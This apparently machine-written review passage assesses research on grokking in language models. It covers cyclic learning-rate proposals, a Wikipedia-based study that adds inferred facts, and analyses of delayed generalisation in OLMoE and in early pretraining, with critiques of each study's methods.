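The main regularisation would come from a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. High rates would throw the model out of its current solution, which Branwen calls catapulting, and low rates would let it settle into a better one. He might add heavy weight decay, but he doubts this would be enough alone, because it moves the model too little. He rates the proposal "unlikely" and suggests trying it first on arithmetic, to see whether it improves performance on the hardest problems faster than ordinary training.

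He cites Kim and colleagues' work as consistent with the plan, and it does support using large models with heavy regularisation on limited data. But their largest model had seven parameters per token, while Branwen's would have roughly 100,000 per word. Their fitted formula for the loss, with N in billions of parameters, is

$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

Increasing the parameter count beyond 1.4 billion would therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.04. The proposal would work as he hopes only if catapulting produced a change that this formula can't predict.

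Branwen's filtering, which would keep only the bare minimum of examples for each skill, is also in tension with Wang and colleagues' results on implied facts. Their networks generalised sooner with more of these facts, which are redundant because they follow from others in the training data. The filtering might make memorising less useful, but it could also leave the model close to the critical dataset size, where grokking takes longest. Removing exact copies while keeping many different inferences would fit Wang and colleagues' results better.

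### Adding implied facts to real questions

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci tried to raise the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The set included comparison questions, such as whether two places were in the same country, and composition questions, which took two or more hops.

The original data had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts, and real collections of facts are often too sparse for a much higher ratio. The researchers estimate that in a large random network of facts, the ratio for two-hop questions can't exceed the average number of atomic facts per entity. They wanted every relation to have a ratio above about 3.6, a threshold they took from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

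They used language models to generate more facts and questions:

| Question type | Original atomic facts | Original inferred facts | Atomic facts after additions | Inferred facts after additions | Final φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 | 60 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition | 200 | 100 | 800 | 5,000 | 6.25 |

They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The table shows the best of three runs with the facts written as short statements. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, isolated facts do not appear in any training inference.

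| Training data and test | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, isolated facts | 59% | 3% |
| Added data, facts used in other inferences | 100% | 93% |
| Added data, isolated facts | 96% | 7% |

The difference between the two question types matches Wang and colleagues' results on synthetic data. The added data had almost no effect on composition questions about isolated facts, even though φ was well above the supposed threshold. Performance on comparison questions also improved less with full Wikipedia paragraphs than with short statements.

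These results don't test the threshold, because the researchers compared a ratio of about 0.5 with much higher ones and tried nothing in between. The comparison dataset also grew from 180 facts to 9,000, so its size, variety or number of atomic facts could have caused much of the improvement.

The high scores may have other causes. The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The places came from a handful of countries, and a place's name may suggest its country, as "Saskatchewan" suggests Canada. The extra data was generated from sample questions by language models that had probably been trained on Wikipedia. The researchers report no check for overlap between the generated questions and the test set. They also define the easier test in two ways, one of which allows combinations seen in training. Some of the 93% score on composition questions could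 therefore come from memorised answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87% on comparison questions, and its o1-mini scored 88% on those and 32% on composition questions. These scores are a poor guide to how well language models combine facts without writing out their reasoning, because o1-mini reasons in writing before it answers, and the small model had trained directly on the relevant facts. Both OpenAI models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

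The researchers claim that even false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning, but they don't compare true additions with false ones. The claim is plausible if the false facts are consistent. A model told that the Louvre is in Canada can validly infer that the Louvre and a museum in Toronto are in the same country. The answer is false, but it follows the rule, unlike the corrupted sums in Doshi and colleagues' experiments. A model trained on false facts would also learn the falsehoods, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

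Improvement on comparison questions does seem to have been somewhat delayed. When the models had just fitted their training data, those trained on the original and expanded data performed similarly on isolated facts. After that, only those trained on the expanded data kept improving. Performance on composition questions about isolated facts did not jump late in training. The study therefore offers some evidence of grokking on real facts, but only for comparison questions, which are the easier kind.

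### Grokking in pretraining runs

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ordinary pretraining by studying ten checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMoE, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on maths, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

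Li and colleagues found that different texts reached a low loss at different times. Across the model as a whole, test performance started to improve only after the model had memorised enough of them, and it then rose steadily rather than in a single late jump. This took longer for maths and code than for the other subjects. They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions and found what they call local grokking. In the maths groups they show, test accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had memorised later.

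The sharp jumps are unconvincing because of how the test questions were grouped. Each group contains the questions that the model answered correctly from a particular checkpoint onward. The model therefore got every question in the group wrong at the previous checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump even if the model as a whole improves gradually. The length of the delay also depends on which training texts were matched with which questions.

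Li and colleagues' measure of memorising has a similar problem, because it doesn't cleanly separate memorising from generalisation. OLMoE saw most of its text about once, so it could reach a low loss on a text before training on it. They recognise this and suggest that the model was combining things it had learned from other texts, which is a form of generalisation.

They also tracked which of OLMoE's specialised subnetworks, called experts, processed each text. Similar texts came to use more similar sequences of experts even after their loss had levelled off. This pattern correlated closely with test performance, but the correlation is based on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to correlate. These results are reasonable evidence that the model keeps reorganising itself after the loss settles, but not that this reorganisation causes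 a late jump.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning in the OLMoE study makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining. They instead tested grammar directly during the first 2,000 steps of training. Each test used two nearly identical sentences, such as one with "the dogs bark" and one with "the dogs barks", and checked whether the model gave the correct one a higher probability.

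The researchers divided the tests according to whether the key phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on tests with familiar phrases before those with unfamiliar ones in five kinds of grammar test. The researchers compared each delay with the delays from 1,000 random divisions of the same tests into groups of the same sizes. They kept a kind of test only if its delay was statistically significant in at least two of three runs, which excluded a sixth kind that showed no delay.

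This is a better test of whether familiar examples come first, but it still doesn't show memorising followed by generalising. Guessing scores 50%, and a model that scores 80% on familiar phrases is not yet close to fitting them perfectly. Its accuracy on unfamiliar phrases could also be well above chance by then. Phrases that appear in the training text also tend to contain more common words, which a model learns earlier, and the random divisions don't control for that.

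The timing is also uncertain. A phrase counted as familiar if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have passed the test on some phrases before seeing them. The results fit gradual learning, in which the model learns common phrases first, at least as well as they fit grokking. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove some phrases from the training text, match them with equally common phrases that remain, and check whether the model gets nearly all the familiar ones right while still guessing on the removed ones.
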